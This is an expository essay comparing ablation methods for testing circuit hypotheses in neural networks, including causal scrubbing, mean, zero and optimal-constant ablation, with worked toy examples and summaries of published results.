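In *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discuss the claim that part of a model doesn't matter for a behaviour. They think researchers usually mean that the behaviour doesn't depend on which of the part's values goes with which prompt, though later components may still depend on the part producing values of the usual kind. If researchers meant that the model never uses the part's output, they could test this by replacing the output with enormous numbers, which would in practice wreck the model.

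Resampling from a random prompt tests this weaker claim directly. Over many draws, the part's output keeps its usual distribution but loses its connection to the current prompt. Zero and mean ablation instead test whether the model would still work with the part deleted or replaced with a constant. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives three objections to these two methods.

One reason to use activations from other prompts is that a constant may be unlike any activation the component produces. For example, if a component's activations form a ring, their mean lies in the middle, where there are no activations.

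A second objection is that training has not constrained how the model responds to such a value, so the effect on performance can be arbitrary. Suppose a model that predicts a number gives larger answers when an irrelevant part is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then make that part look useful on data where the model guesses too high, and harmful on data where it guesses too low.

The third objection to constants is that they remove variation the model may rely on. The appendix describes a hypothetical model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model during training. The model normally uses modules M1 and M2, but M3 takes over if M2 is off. If M2's mean is zero, both zero and mean ablation activate M3, so performance hardly changes and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling keeps M2 on but makes it supply information from the wrong prompt, so performance drops.

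Chan and colleagues concede that this last example is somewhat unrealistic. It shows how replacing activations with a constant can hide a part's normal role. But the drop under resampling also includes the harm done by false information, so its size doesn't measure how much M2 contributes. Not everyone accepts the argument, and researchers at OpenAI prefer mean ablation.

### Causal scrubbing step by step

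A circuit specifies which parts of a model matter. Causal scrubbing tests a more detailed hypothesis that also specifies what information each part carries. The hypothesis consists of three things:

- G, the model drawn as a graph
- I, a simpler graph whose nodes compute understandable features of the prompt
- c, a correspondence that assigns each node of I to its own node in G, so that every edge in I also exists in G

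If two prompts have the same value at a node of I, the hypothesis implies that the researcher can exchange their activations at the corresponding node of G. Nodes of G with no counterpart in I are unimportant, so any prompt can supply their activations. The algorithm makes all these exchanges together:

1. Draw a random reference prompt from the dataset and start at the output.
2. For each important input to the current node, draw a new prompt at random from those that match the reference at the corresponding node of I. This prompt becomes the reference for that branch.
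3. For the unimportant inputs to the current node, draw one prompt without restriction and use its activations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 along each branch back to the model's input, and insert the branch's latest prompt there.
5. Run the computation forward and record the loss. Repeat the whole procedure for many reference prompts and average the losses.

The average is the scrubbed loss. Redwood Research compares it with the model's ordinary loss and with the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the prompts:

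loss recovered = 100 × (L(shuffled) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(shuffled) − L(model))

The main worked example is a model that reads three numbers, z1, z2 and z3, and predicts a true-or-false label. According to the hypothesis, node A checks whether z1 is above 3, node B checks whether z2 is above 3, and node D combines them with an "or". A further node, C, also feeds into D but doesn't matter. If the reference prompt is (5, 6, 7), the algorithm might draw these prompts:

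| Node | What the new prompt must preserve | Prompt drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | z1 or z2 is above 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | z1 is above 3, as in D's prompt | (6, 1, 2) |
| B | z2 is not above 3, as in D's prompt | (9, 2, 5) |
| C | Nothing | (1, 7, 3) |

The prompt for A supplies only z1, because the hypothesis implies that A does not use z2 or z3. Those two inputs come from another random prompt, and the algorithm treats B's inputs the same way. If the hypothesis is right, A still signals yes, B signals no, and D outputs "true" as it did for the reference prompt.

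To see how a wrong hypothesis scores lower, suppose that the label is "true" exactly when z1 or z2 is above 3, that each condition holds independently on half the prompts, and that the model is always right. If the loss is the error rate, the correct hypothesis has a scrubbed loss of 0 and recovers 100%.

Now suppose a researcher claims that B doesn't matter either, so the algorithm resamples B freely. On the half of prompts where z1 is above 3, the output is still correct, because it is "true" whatever B is. On the other half, the output depends on B, and a random B is wrong half the time, so the scrubbed error rate is 1/4. With shuffled labels the error rate would be 3/8, because output and label are each "true" three quarters of the time and disagree with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4. The wrong hypothesis therefore recovers (3/8 − 1/4) / (3/8), or 33%.

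### Results and computing cost

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The basic hypothesis specified three heads and what each one checks. Adding either of two claims about how the heads obtain their information gave 88% or 84% of loss recovered, and adding both gave 72%. Scores fell as the hypothesis became more specific because a more specific hypothesis allows more activations to be exchanged. The most detailed version combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

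The second case was induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" when "A" comes up again. In a two-layer model, the standard account of the heads responsible recovered only 35%. The researchers raised this to 86% by allowing more routes for information, for example by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. The low first score was useful because it showed that a widely accepted explanation left out much of the mechanism.

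The algorithm can need a lot of computation because it follows each path separately. If two later components read the same head, the hypothesis may require a different donor for each, so the algorithm has to compute the head twice. Everything upstream of the head may then need separate copies too. In a transformer, an important node can feed important nodes in every later layer. If each of L layers has w important nodes, all connected in this way, a path can either pass through one of the w nodes in a layer or skip that layer, which gives (1 + w)^L paths. Two nodes in each of 12 layers give 3^12, or 531,441, paths. The algorithm doesn't have to expand unimportant inputs this way, so a hypothesis with few connections needs much less computation. In a discussion under the post, one of the researchers confirmed that the amount of computation is exponential in the worst case.

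### One donor, many donors and the mean

A common objection to resampling is that the donor prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, as it did in the circuit for athletes' sports. The commenter who debated Miller and colleagues thought the quantity to measure was the average output over all donor prompts.

Replacing an activation with one from a randomly chosen prompt can give an output above or below the average over all such replacements, but these errors cancel over many draws. Using the mean activation instead gives the same output every time, and because the network is nonlinear, that output can differ from the average however many prompts are used to compute the mean.

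Consider a neuron that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. The circuit contributes x to its input and the complement contributes y, so its output is max(0, x + y). Let y be +2 on half of the donors and −2 on the other half:

| Replacement for y | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 | Effect of raising x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor with +2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
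| Donor with −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average output over donors | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The circuit's signal looks twice as effective under mean ablation as it is on average over donors. Subtracting a baseline doesn't fix this, because the effect of x itself has changed. For a smooth function f with a single variable y, the gap is roughly

E[f(x, y)] − f(x, E[y]) ≈ ½ × f″ × Var(y)

where f″ is the curvature of f in y, taken at the mean. The gap grows with the curvature and with the spread of y. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the logit difference as a mostly linear function of the residual stream. The mean should therefore work well for components that write straight to the output, and less reliably for those that act through later MLPs or attention heads.

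Averaging over donor prompts removes the bias towards a wrong answer only if the donors are a representative sample. If every donor has the opposite answer, the bias remains however many are averaged. Causal scrubbing draws donors from the whole dataset, so some of them share the original prompt's answer.

The score also depends on whether the researcher averages losses or margins. Causal scrubbing calculates a loss for each run and then averages the losses. Suppose that the correct output at x = 1 is 1.5 and the loss is the squared error. Individual donors give outputs of 3 or 0, which average to the correct value, but each output has a loss of 2.25, so the average loss is also 2.25. A score based on this loss counts variation between donors as error, whereas averaging margins lets the variation cancel. Later experiments address whether resampling also ranks competing circuits wrongly.

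### Combinations that never occur together

Each activation that resampling inserts comes from a real run of the model, but the model may never produce those activations in that combination. In an IOI test, the circuit may be processing John and Mary while the rest of the model holds activations from a prompt about Alice, Bob and Carol. Causal scrubbing can mix activations from dozens of prompts in one run. The argument that resampling keeps the model in familiar conditions therefore holds for each activation separately, but not necessarily for the combination.

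As a compromise, Redwood Research by default uses the same donor for all unimportant inputs to a node, but different donors for different nodes. It says in the appendix that the inputs should stay "somewhat reasonable", with some of their usual correlations, but is unsure which correlations matter. Sampling every unimportant node separately would not be well defined, because one can redraw the same model with different nodes.

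Breaking correlations can distort the score in either direction. Suppose two components always output the same random value, with variance 1, and a later layer adds them. Their sum has variance 4, but if the values come from separate donors, the variance falls to 2. If the variation was interference that hurt the model, the scrubbed model now performs better, and the hypothesis gets a higher score because it omits the correlation. If one component instead outputs the negative of the other, they normally cancel, and using separate donors adds noise that the intact model doesn't have, which can lower the score.

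Suitable donor prompts may also be hard to find. Redwood Research notes that perhaps only one text on the web has a particular set of names at particular positions. Testing a hypothesis about a continuous quantity is similarly difficult, because causal scrubbing exchanges activations only between prompts for which that quantity is exactly equal, and there may be no two such prompts.

### Hypotheses that scrubbing cannot tell apart

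In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) tested the method on small artificial graphs whose workings they knew. One graph added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers compared all 24 hypotheses about that order. Hypotheses further from the truth generally had higher scrubbed losses, as they should.

Other tests exposed weaknesses, including that scrubbing can fail to reject a hypothesis that describes the wrong procedure. One graph took two digits from 1 to 9, x0 and x1, and checked whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1. A hypothesis with a single node that checks whether x0 is greater than x1 had a scrubbed loss of 0, because the two checks always agree for positive numbers and a single node doesn't specify the steps inside it. A hypothesis that breaks its procedure into several nodes specifies more steps to test, so it is easier to refute.

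Causal scrubbing also lets researchers redraw the model's graph in any way that leaves its outputs unchanged. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the work, calls this freedom one of the method's biggest theoretical problems.

The other weakness is more serious, because the hypothesis is wrong about the graph's outputs. The task was to add several numbers, the last of which was always +1 or −1. The graph added them all and then wrongly added 2, so its average error was 2. The false hypothesis was that the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing replaces that number at random. Half the time it stays the same and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time +1 becomes −1, which cancels the graph's mistake, so the error is 0. In the remaining quarter −1 becomes +1 and the error is 4. The average is again 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of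 the loss.

Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on individual prompts, which would have revealed the problem. They expect such cancellation mainly where the model performs poorly, because an incorrect swap of activations can then improve some of its answers. Redwood Research had already warned of a related case, where a hypothesis omits components that work against the right answer. Resampling these components can raise performance and hide the drop caused by other omissions.

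Switching to another formal test doesn't solve the problem. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared causal scrubbing with two alternatives and found that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

In a discussion of causal scrubbing's pitfalls, one of the researchers who developed it regretted having presented it as a test of hypotheses. The researcher preferred to describe it as a way to compute a strong prediction of a hypothesis, that performance will hold up when all the permitted exchanges are made at once. A drop in performance shows that the hypothesis is wrong somewhere, but a hypothesis can pass this demanding check and still be false. This description answers the complaint that scrubbing accepts some false hypotheses, but it also makes a high score less conclusive.

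The reply is less helpful for interpreting intermediate scores. A few months after publication, one of the researchers wrote in the comments that they no longer knew what such scores meant. An explanation that scores 50% could be mostly right but lack minor details, or it could be basically wrong. The researcher proposed judging explanations by their usefulness instead, for example by whether they help people construct inputs that fool the model. A later comment still called the measure the most reasonable one available, and said the low scores were part of the reason the team abandoned interpretability research.

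## The case for replacing activations with constants

The main argument for using a constant is that it avoids the false evidence that a donor prompt can introduce. The constant is the same on every prompt, so it carries no information about the current one, and a well-chosen constant doesn't favour any particular wrong answer.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give a minimal example. A classifier has two possible inputs and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. Normally it gives the right label a probability of 1. If a researcher could remove only the component's information, the sensible output would be 0.5 for each label, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). If the researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite.

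Li and Janson call a method a total ablation if the replacement is statistically independent of the current prompt. Zeros, means and activations from randomly drawn prompts qualify. Adding noise doesn't, because the result still depends on the original activation. Activations from a copy of the current prompt with only the names changed don't qualify either, because the copy keeps the rest of the sentence. An activation from a random prompt therefore contains no more information about the current prompt than a constant does, but it adds specific information about a different prompt.

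Constants are also easier to use on ordinary text because they don't require a matching prompt. Resampling works best when the donor prompt matches the original token by token, which is often impossible to arrange. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so patching position by position replaces the activation at "city" with the one at "a", and the activation at "in" with the one at "city".

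### Which prompts the mean comes from

The invented model from earlier, with margin a·g + d, shows how much it can matter whether the mean comes from task prompts or from general text. The circuit supplies a = 2, and the amplifier g is 3 on every task prompt. Suppose that in ordinary text g is 3 at the one position in ten where a name should come next, and 0 everywhere else. Its mean over general text is then 0.3. If d averages 0 in both sets, the scores are:

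| Constants for g and d | g | d | Margin | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over task prompts | 3 | 0 | 6 | 86% |
| Mean over general text | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 9% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With the general mean, a circuit has to include g to score well, almost as it would with zeros. The general mean has the advantage over zero of preserving any offset that a component adds to all text, but it may be a value that never occurs, as 0.3 is here.

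A mean can also accidentally contain information about the current prompt. IOI prompts differ in length, and Li and Janson noticed that only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean at that position is that prompt's activation. They solved this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI use the general mean in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which should make circuits small enough to understand in full. They tested the models on 20 tasks that require a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation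 mark that opened it.

A node in these circuits is a neuron or a channel, meaning one coordinate of what a component reads or writes. A gradient-based search looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15. It freezes every node outside the circuit at that node's mean over the pretraining data, at every token position. At that loss, the circuit gives the right token a probability of about 86%. Gao and colleagues found that circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

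The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the prompt.

The search shows that a circuit is enough for the task. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, Gao and colleagues ablated it and left the rest of the model intact. Performance collapsed, although the circuit was a tiny fraction of the model.

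Replacing an activation with a constant also directly tests the claim that its variation doesn't matter. In the string circuit, the head's query, which helps determine the tokens it attends to, seemed to be the same on every prompt. Fixing the query at one value across the pretraining data raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for zeroing the attention output.

Pruned circuits often give poorly calibrated probabilities, so Gao and colleagues fit a scale and a shift to the final logits. This makes the scores harder to interpret, and they say it is unclear whether it is principled. In the invented model, the general mean leaves a margin of 0.6, which a fitted scale of 10 would turn into 6, so the circuit could leave out the amplifier after all. Similarly, in their circuit for counting nested brackets, ablating the last MLP raises the loss, but the circuit can do without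 that MLP if the researchers rescale one earlier activation.

### Easier and harder tests than the mean

Gao and colleagues explain their choice of the mean in an appendix, where they compare it with two kinds of resampling. Patching between matched prompts was an easier test than using the mean. In one task, the model must track whether a variable is a set or a string to predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows its name. The two prompts in a pair use the same variable name, while different pairs use different names. Patching within a pair never changes the name, so a circuit can leave out the part that copies the name to the last token and still score well. Replacing activations with their pretraining mean removes the name, so the circuit has to include that part.

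The researchers report that in early experiments good scores were substantially easier to get with patching, but that the resulting circuits were unsatisfying when inspected. They give no figures for either observation.

Causal scrubbing requires that irrelevant nodes be able to take any value from the pretraining data, which Gao and colleagues found much harder to achieve than fixing those nodes at the average. It also requires that activations with the same meaning be interchangeable, and this held for only some of their tasks. They accept that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, and that full confidence will eventually require some variant of it.

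Resampling was an easier test than mean ablation when the donor prompts were matched, and a harder one when they came from the whole pretraining set. The choice of donor prompts affects how strict a test is at least as much as whether the replacement is a constant.

In the appendix, Gao and colleagues also answer the three objections to constants that Chan and colleagues raised. One objection is that a mean can be an unfamiliar value. Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated node, and that an unfamiliar value should then hurt performance much more often than help it. They argue that unpredictable effects should also make scores noisier and lower on average, and so are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

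The remaining objection was that replacing a module with a constant may activate a backup module. Suppose M3 takes over whenever M2 is constant, so the search keeps M3 and discards M2. Ablating M3 in the intact model would expose the mistake, because M2 would still be working and little would change. Gao and colleagues rely on ablating the circuit to catch such cases, though they say this only makes them less likely. They ablate the whole circuit at once, so a drop in performance could come from parts other than M3.

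The paper's argument that unfamiliar values rarely help is plausible for a circuit chosen in advance. It is weaker for a search that compares very many circuits and keeps the best, because the search will tend to select the rare cases where an unfamiliar value happens to help. The next section explains the criticisms made in a later replication of the work.

### Circuits made of single neurons

Mean ablation has also produced strong results in an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues asked whether circuits made of single MLP neurons could be as small as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations in terms of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

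The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the margin, kept those with the largest effects, and set the rest to their means. For each version, they chose the neurons using 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 others.

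About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The two results together are stronger evidence than high faithfulness alone.

Circuits defined by connections were much larger. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 connections between them, and needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. The figure of 200 neurons, like any node-level result, doesn't show how many connections the behaviour requires.

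Arora and colleagues appear to take the mean over the task's own prompts, since their formulas use the same symbol for both datasets. That mean preserves the signal that a verb comes next. The attention heads also run normally throughout, because they aren't nodes of this graph. The result therefore concerns the 200 neurons' role in choosing between singular and plural, with much of the sentence processing already provided.

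The researchers repeated part of the study, replacing activations with zeros and without using matched pairs to choose the neurons. Single neurons still gave the sparsest circuits, and the same gradient method was still the best way to select them.

### Fitting the constant

Zero and the mean are two of the possible constants. The mean is the constant closest to the component's real activations in squared distance. If everything after the component is linear, the mean also gives the outputs closest to the full model's. Transformers are not linear, so another constant may match the outputs better. Li and Janson propose searching for that constant directly.

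They begin with the question of how well the model could have performed a task without a given component. Write M(x) for the full model's output on prompt x, M(x, a) for its output when the component's activation is set to a, and L for the loss that measures the difference between two outputs. Optimal ablation uses the constant

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(x, a), M(x) ) ]

where the average E runs over the task's prompts. In their circuit experiments, L is the KL divergence. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

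No other total ablation can have a lower loss. A random replacement is a constant drawn at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from the possible constants. That average cannot be lower than the loss at a*, which is the lowest loss any constant can give.

Li and Janson use this result to separate two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information the model needs, while spoofing inserts misleading information. The misleading information may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may contradict what other components supply and push later activations into states that never arose in training. Every total ablation deletes all of a component's information about the prompt, so they attribute any loss above that of the optimal constant to spoofing. They add that even the optimal constant can mislead the model if a component always sends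 a strong, specific signal, because there may be no neutral value to choose.

### How much of the loss is spoofing

To measure the difference, Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, one at a time, on IOI prompts. One of their methods was counterfactual ablation, a form of resampling that replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence but with random new names. The last column below shows how closely each method's ranking of the components by importance matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation, where 1 is a perfect match.

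| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Activation from a random task prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual activation | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
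| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal and counterfactual ablation give similar losses for the median component. On average, however, the counterfactual loss is more than eight times as large, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

A counterfactual prompt keeps the rest of the sentence, so replacing an activation with its value from that prompt removes less information than replacing it with a constant. Li and Janson argue that the higher loss under counterfactual replacement is therefore evidence that spoofing causes most of the increase in loss.

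They also compared a fitted constant with noise in a study of factual recall in GPT-2 XL. After ablating the subject of a sentence, such as "France" in "France is the capital of", they restored the clean last-token activations of five attention layers at a time. Their slides, which give this form of the prompt, describe the constant as roughly "generic country". With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability of the right answer, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. Restoring groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore separated important layers from unimportant ones more sharply. The description "generic country" also shows that a constant fitted to a task can keep what its prompts have in common, as a task mean does.

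### Circuits found with fitted constants

Each circuit has its own best constants, which makes searching for circuits harder. ACDC tests edges one by one, so it would have to refit the constants for every candidate circuit. Li and Janson's alternative, uniform gradient sampling, gives each edge a probability of belonging to the circuit and adjusts these probabilities and the constants together.

The new search improves on ACDC even without fitted constants. Under counterfactual ablation, it found an IOI circuit with 385 edges and a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable KL divergence had about twice as many edges.

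Li and Janson then ran the search with each ablation method. At 1,000 edges, the loss of the IOI circuit under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than with random donors. The comparison with counterfactual ablation is the most informative, because the definition of optimal ablation almost guarantees a lower loss than with means or random donors. The guarantee isn't complete here because they used one fitted constant at all token positions but let the means and donors vary by position.

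They also compared these circuits with the ones that earlier researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade circuit's on IOI, and 42% lower on the task of completing a range of years. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges than the handmade ones had losses 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on the year task.

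Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation. The handmade circuits were built from a detailed study of the model and probably contain the important components, so a good measure should rate them highly. But the fitted constants could also produce this result by making up for what the handmade circuits leave out, which would narrow the gap between better and worse circuits.

### Whether a fitted constant can do work the model doesn't

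The invented model shows how a constant can make up for an omission. Let half the prompts have a = 2 and d = +1, and the other half, where the other name is correct, have a = −2 and d = −1. The amplifier g is always 3. Measured as the logit of the first name minus the logit of the second, the full model's margin is 7 on one kind of prompt and −7 on the other. If the researcher keeps a and replaces g and d with constants, the average squared error is

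½(2g + d − 7)² + ½(−2g + d + 7)² = (2g − 7)² + d²

This is zero when g = 3.5 and d = 0:

| Replacement for g and d | g | d | Logit difference recovered | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0% | 49 |
| Random donor | 3 | +1 or −1 | 86% on average | 2 |
| Mean | 3 | 0 | 86% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 3.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The circuit matches the full model perfectly, although g is never 3.5 on a real prompt. The constant makes up for the evidence d no longer provides by turning up the amplifier, and this raises the circuit's faithfulness score.

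The example also casts doubt on how Li and Janson measure spoofing. The mean has an error of 1 and the optimal constant has none, so by their reasoning the whole error is spoofing. But the mean gives the model no false information, since 3 is the true value of g and a d of 0 is an absence of evidence. The error comes from deleting d, and the optimal constant hides it by compensating for the deletion. A counterfactual donor with neutral names would also supply g = 3 and d = 0, so its error would be 1 without any spoofing. A higher loss under counterfactual ablation is therefore weaker evidence of spoofing than it seems.

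Whether 100% is the wrong score depends on what the researcher wants to know. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the ablated parts. For that question 100% is right, because a already identifies the right name without d. A researcher who wants to know what the model uses would prefer 86%, since d supplies a seventh of the margin on every prompt. Even with fitted constants, the researcher can detect the omission of d by measuring completeness. If the researcher ablates a and keeps g and d, the best constant for a is 0, and a margin of 1 out of 7 remains. Completeness is then 14%, while the ideal is 0.

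Li and Janson acknowledge the related problem that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, especially if several routes lead to the same answer. They think this is unlikely for a sufficiently complex task, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms that could perform it. This answers only part of the objection, because in the invented model no mechanism is dormant and the constant strengthens one that is already running. The argument also depends on the task being complex, so it is weaker for IOI, which is fairly simple.

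The researchers fit one constant for each component rather than each edge, partly because separate constants for each edge might increase the model's computational capacity. This still leaves about 19,000 fitted numbers in GPT-2 small. They also restrict each head's constant to directions in which the head can write. Neither limit would exclude a value of 3.5, because neither restricts a constant's size. A researcher could catch this case by comparing the fitted constant with the component's real activations, but the check would fail if g ranged from 2 to 4 across prompts, because 3.5 would fall within that range.

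## The case for ablating random or worst-case subsets

Some researchers think that ablating the circuit's whole complement at once, as the usual test does, is a bigger problem than the choice of replacement activations (zeros, means or donors). Two components outside the circuit may have large effects that cancel. Removing both then changes nothing, so they look irrelevant in the test.

Suppose the circuit contributes 2 to the margin for the right answer, and two outside components, P and Q, contribute +5 and −5. Zeroing them in different combinations gives these results:

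| Ablated | Margin | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 100% |
| P and Q | 2 | 100% |
| P only | −3 | −150% |
| Q only | 7 | 350% |

The circuit gets a perfect score on the usual test, although removing either P or Q alone changes the margin by 5. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues conclude in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that both components matter in such a case. They count parts as unimportant only if ablating any combination of them leaves the output unchanged.

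When researchers build a circuit by hand, errors would cancel this neatly only by coincidence. An automated search makes such cancellation much more likely, because choosing which nodes to keep also means choosing which errors to combine. There are about 166 million ways to keep three nodes out of 1,000.

A search can even find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. If half of a model's 1,000 nodes add 1 to the margin for some token and the other half subtract 1, the model's margin is 0, so it doesn't favor that token. But if the search keeps three of the positive nodes and zeroes everything else, the margin is 3. In a real model, the contributions vary between prompts, so the search has to find nodes that raise the margin across the dataset, but it also has far more nodes to choose from.

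### A replication with weight-sparse models

Jacob Drori replicated the work of Gao and colleagues as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program and found signs of this problem, which he reports in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. One reason for concern was that vision researchers had earlier got good performance from a model with random weights just by masking parts of it.

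Drori trained two-layer transformers on short stories and searched for circuits on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified form of IOI that ends in "him" or "her", and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The original result mostly replicated. On the first two tasks, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same loss, and the circuits looked interpretable. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

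He then gave the pronoun task nonsensical answers. After "when rita went to the woods," the right answer was now "when", and after the same sentence about Leo it was "is". The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so a circuit's size gives some evidence of whether the model performs the task. But 30 nodes is still small, and a researcher who saw only the circuit's size and accuracy would have had little reason to doubt it.

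Some circuits for the real tasks also worked differently from the model. In one pronoun circuit, all the attention went through a single head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still got the right answer because its only value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. The full model has many other value nodes, so attending equally to every token would presumably have mixed in information from the rest of the sentence.

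Individual nodes also behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. One node in an IOI circuit had a positive activation when the first name was female and a negative one when it was male, which raised or lowered the logit for "him". In the full model, that node's activation at the last token didn't depend on the first name. A node in another circuit distinguished questions from statements, but not in the full model. Someone who interpreted these nodes from the circuit alone would have described the model wrongly.

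The last test was whether the circuits generalise as the model does. In the simplified IOI task, the pronoun has to match the first name, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori ran the search only on prompts whose two names had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. Only matching the first name works when both names have the same gender.

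Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. The full model gave it an average probability of 0.81, so it must have been using the first rule, or something close to it. A circuit that reproduced the model's mechanism would have generalised correctly to same-gender prompts, even though the prompts used in the search didn't distinguish the two rules.

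All these circuits came from zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Drori switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave much smaller circuits at the same loss. He later thought this might have been a mistake and that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. A commenter who had run similar experiments was surprised by the difference in size and had generally found the opposite.

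Drori's replication shows that a circuit can have low loss, small size and an interpretable appearance and still misrepresent the model. It doesn't show that the circuits of Gao and colleagues, which also passed a test of necessity, have the same faults. Drori also compared each circuit with the 20 nodes whose individual ablation raised the loss most. Every circuit he examined did poorly, but he doubted the measure, because many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep later activations in their normal range.

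### How layer normalisation can inflate a weak signal

Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, is one reason a small circuit can do too well. Transformers usually apply it before each layer and again before computing the logits. Ablating most of the model shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation scales up whatever remains.

For example, suppose the full model's residual stream has size 10, with a component of 5 in the direction that favours the right answer. Normalisation divides by the size, which gives a signal of 0.5. If the circuit's stream has a component of only 1 in that direction but a total size of 1.25, its normalised signal is 0.8. This is stronger than the full model's signal, although the circuit supplies only a fifth of the original evidence.

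Drori tested this explanation by freezing the scales. He ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the number by which each normalisation divided its input, and used the same numbers when he ran the circuit. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be 1/10, or 0.1. As expected, circuits had to be much larger to reach a given loss.

Freezing did not reliably make the circuits generalise better. On same-gender IOI prompts, circuits found with frozen scales did better than those from the ordinary search in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, which surprised him. He had tuned the search once for each model and task and reused those settings for all 100 runs, so one lucky or unlucky choice of settings could have affected every run. Freezing the scales prevents weak signals from being amplified, but two omitted components can still cancel, as P and Q do in the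 earlier example without any normalisation.

### The same outputs from a different mechanism

These results depend on the distinction between reproducing a model's outputs and reproducing the mechanism that computes them. The faithfulness scores in earlier sections measure only the first. The second, often called mechanistic faithfulness, is hard to test in a language model because nobody knows the true mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, August 2025), an informal note, illustrates the difference with a network whose mechanism is known exactly.

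The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It needs two neurons per number, one that passes on positive values and one that flips the sign of negative values. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate it. A transcoder is a network that predicts a layer's output from its input, using features trained so that only a few are active at once. On random inputs, the transcoder learned the same two operations as the original network.

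He then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, throughout the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer, so it could use one active feature where the original network uses three neurons. The original network does not treat that input specially, so the transcoder had memorised something the network had not.

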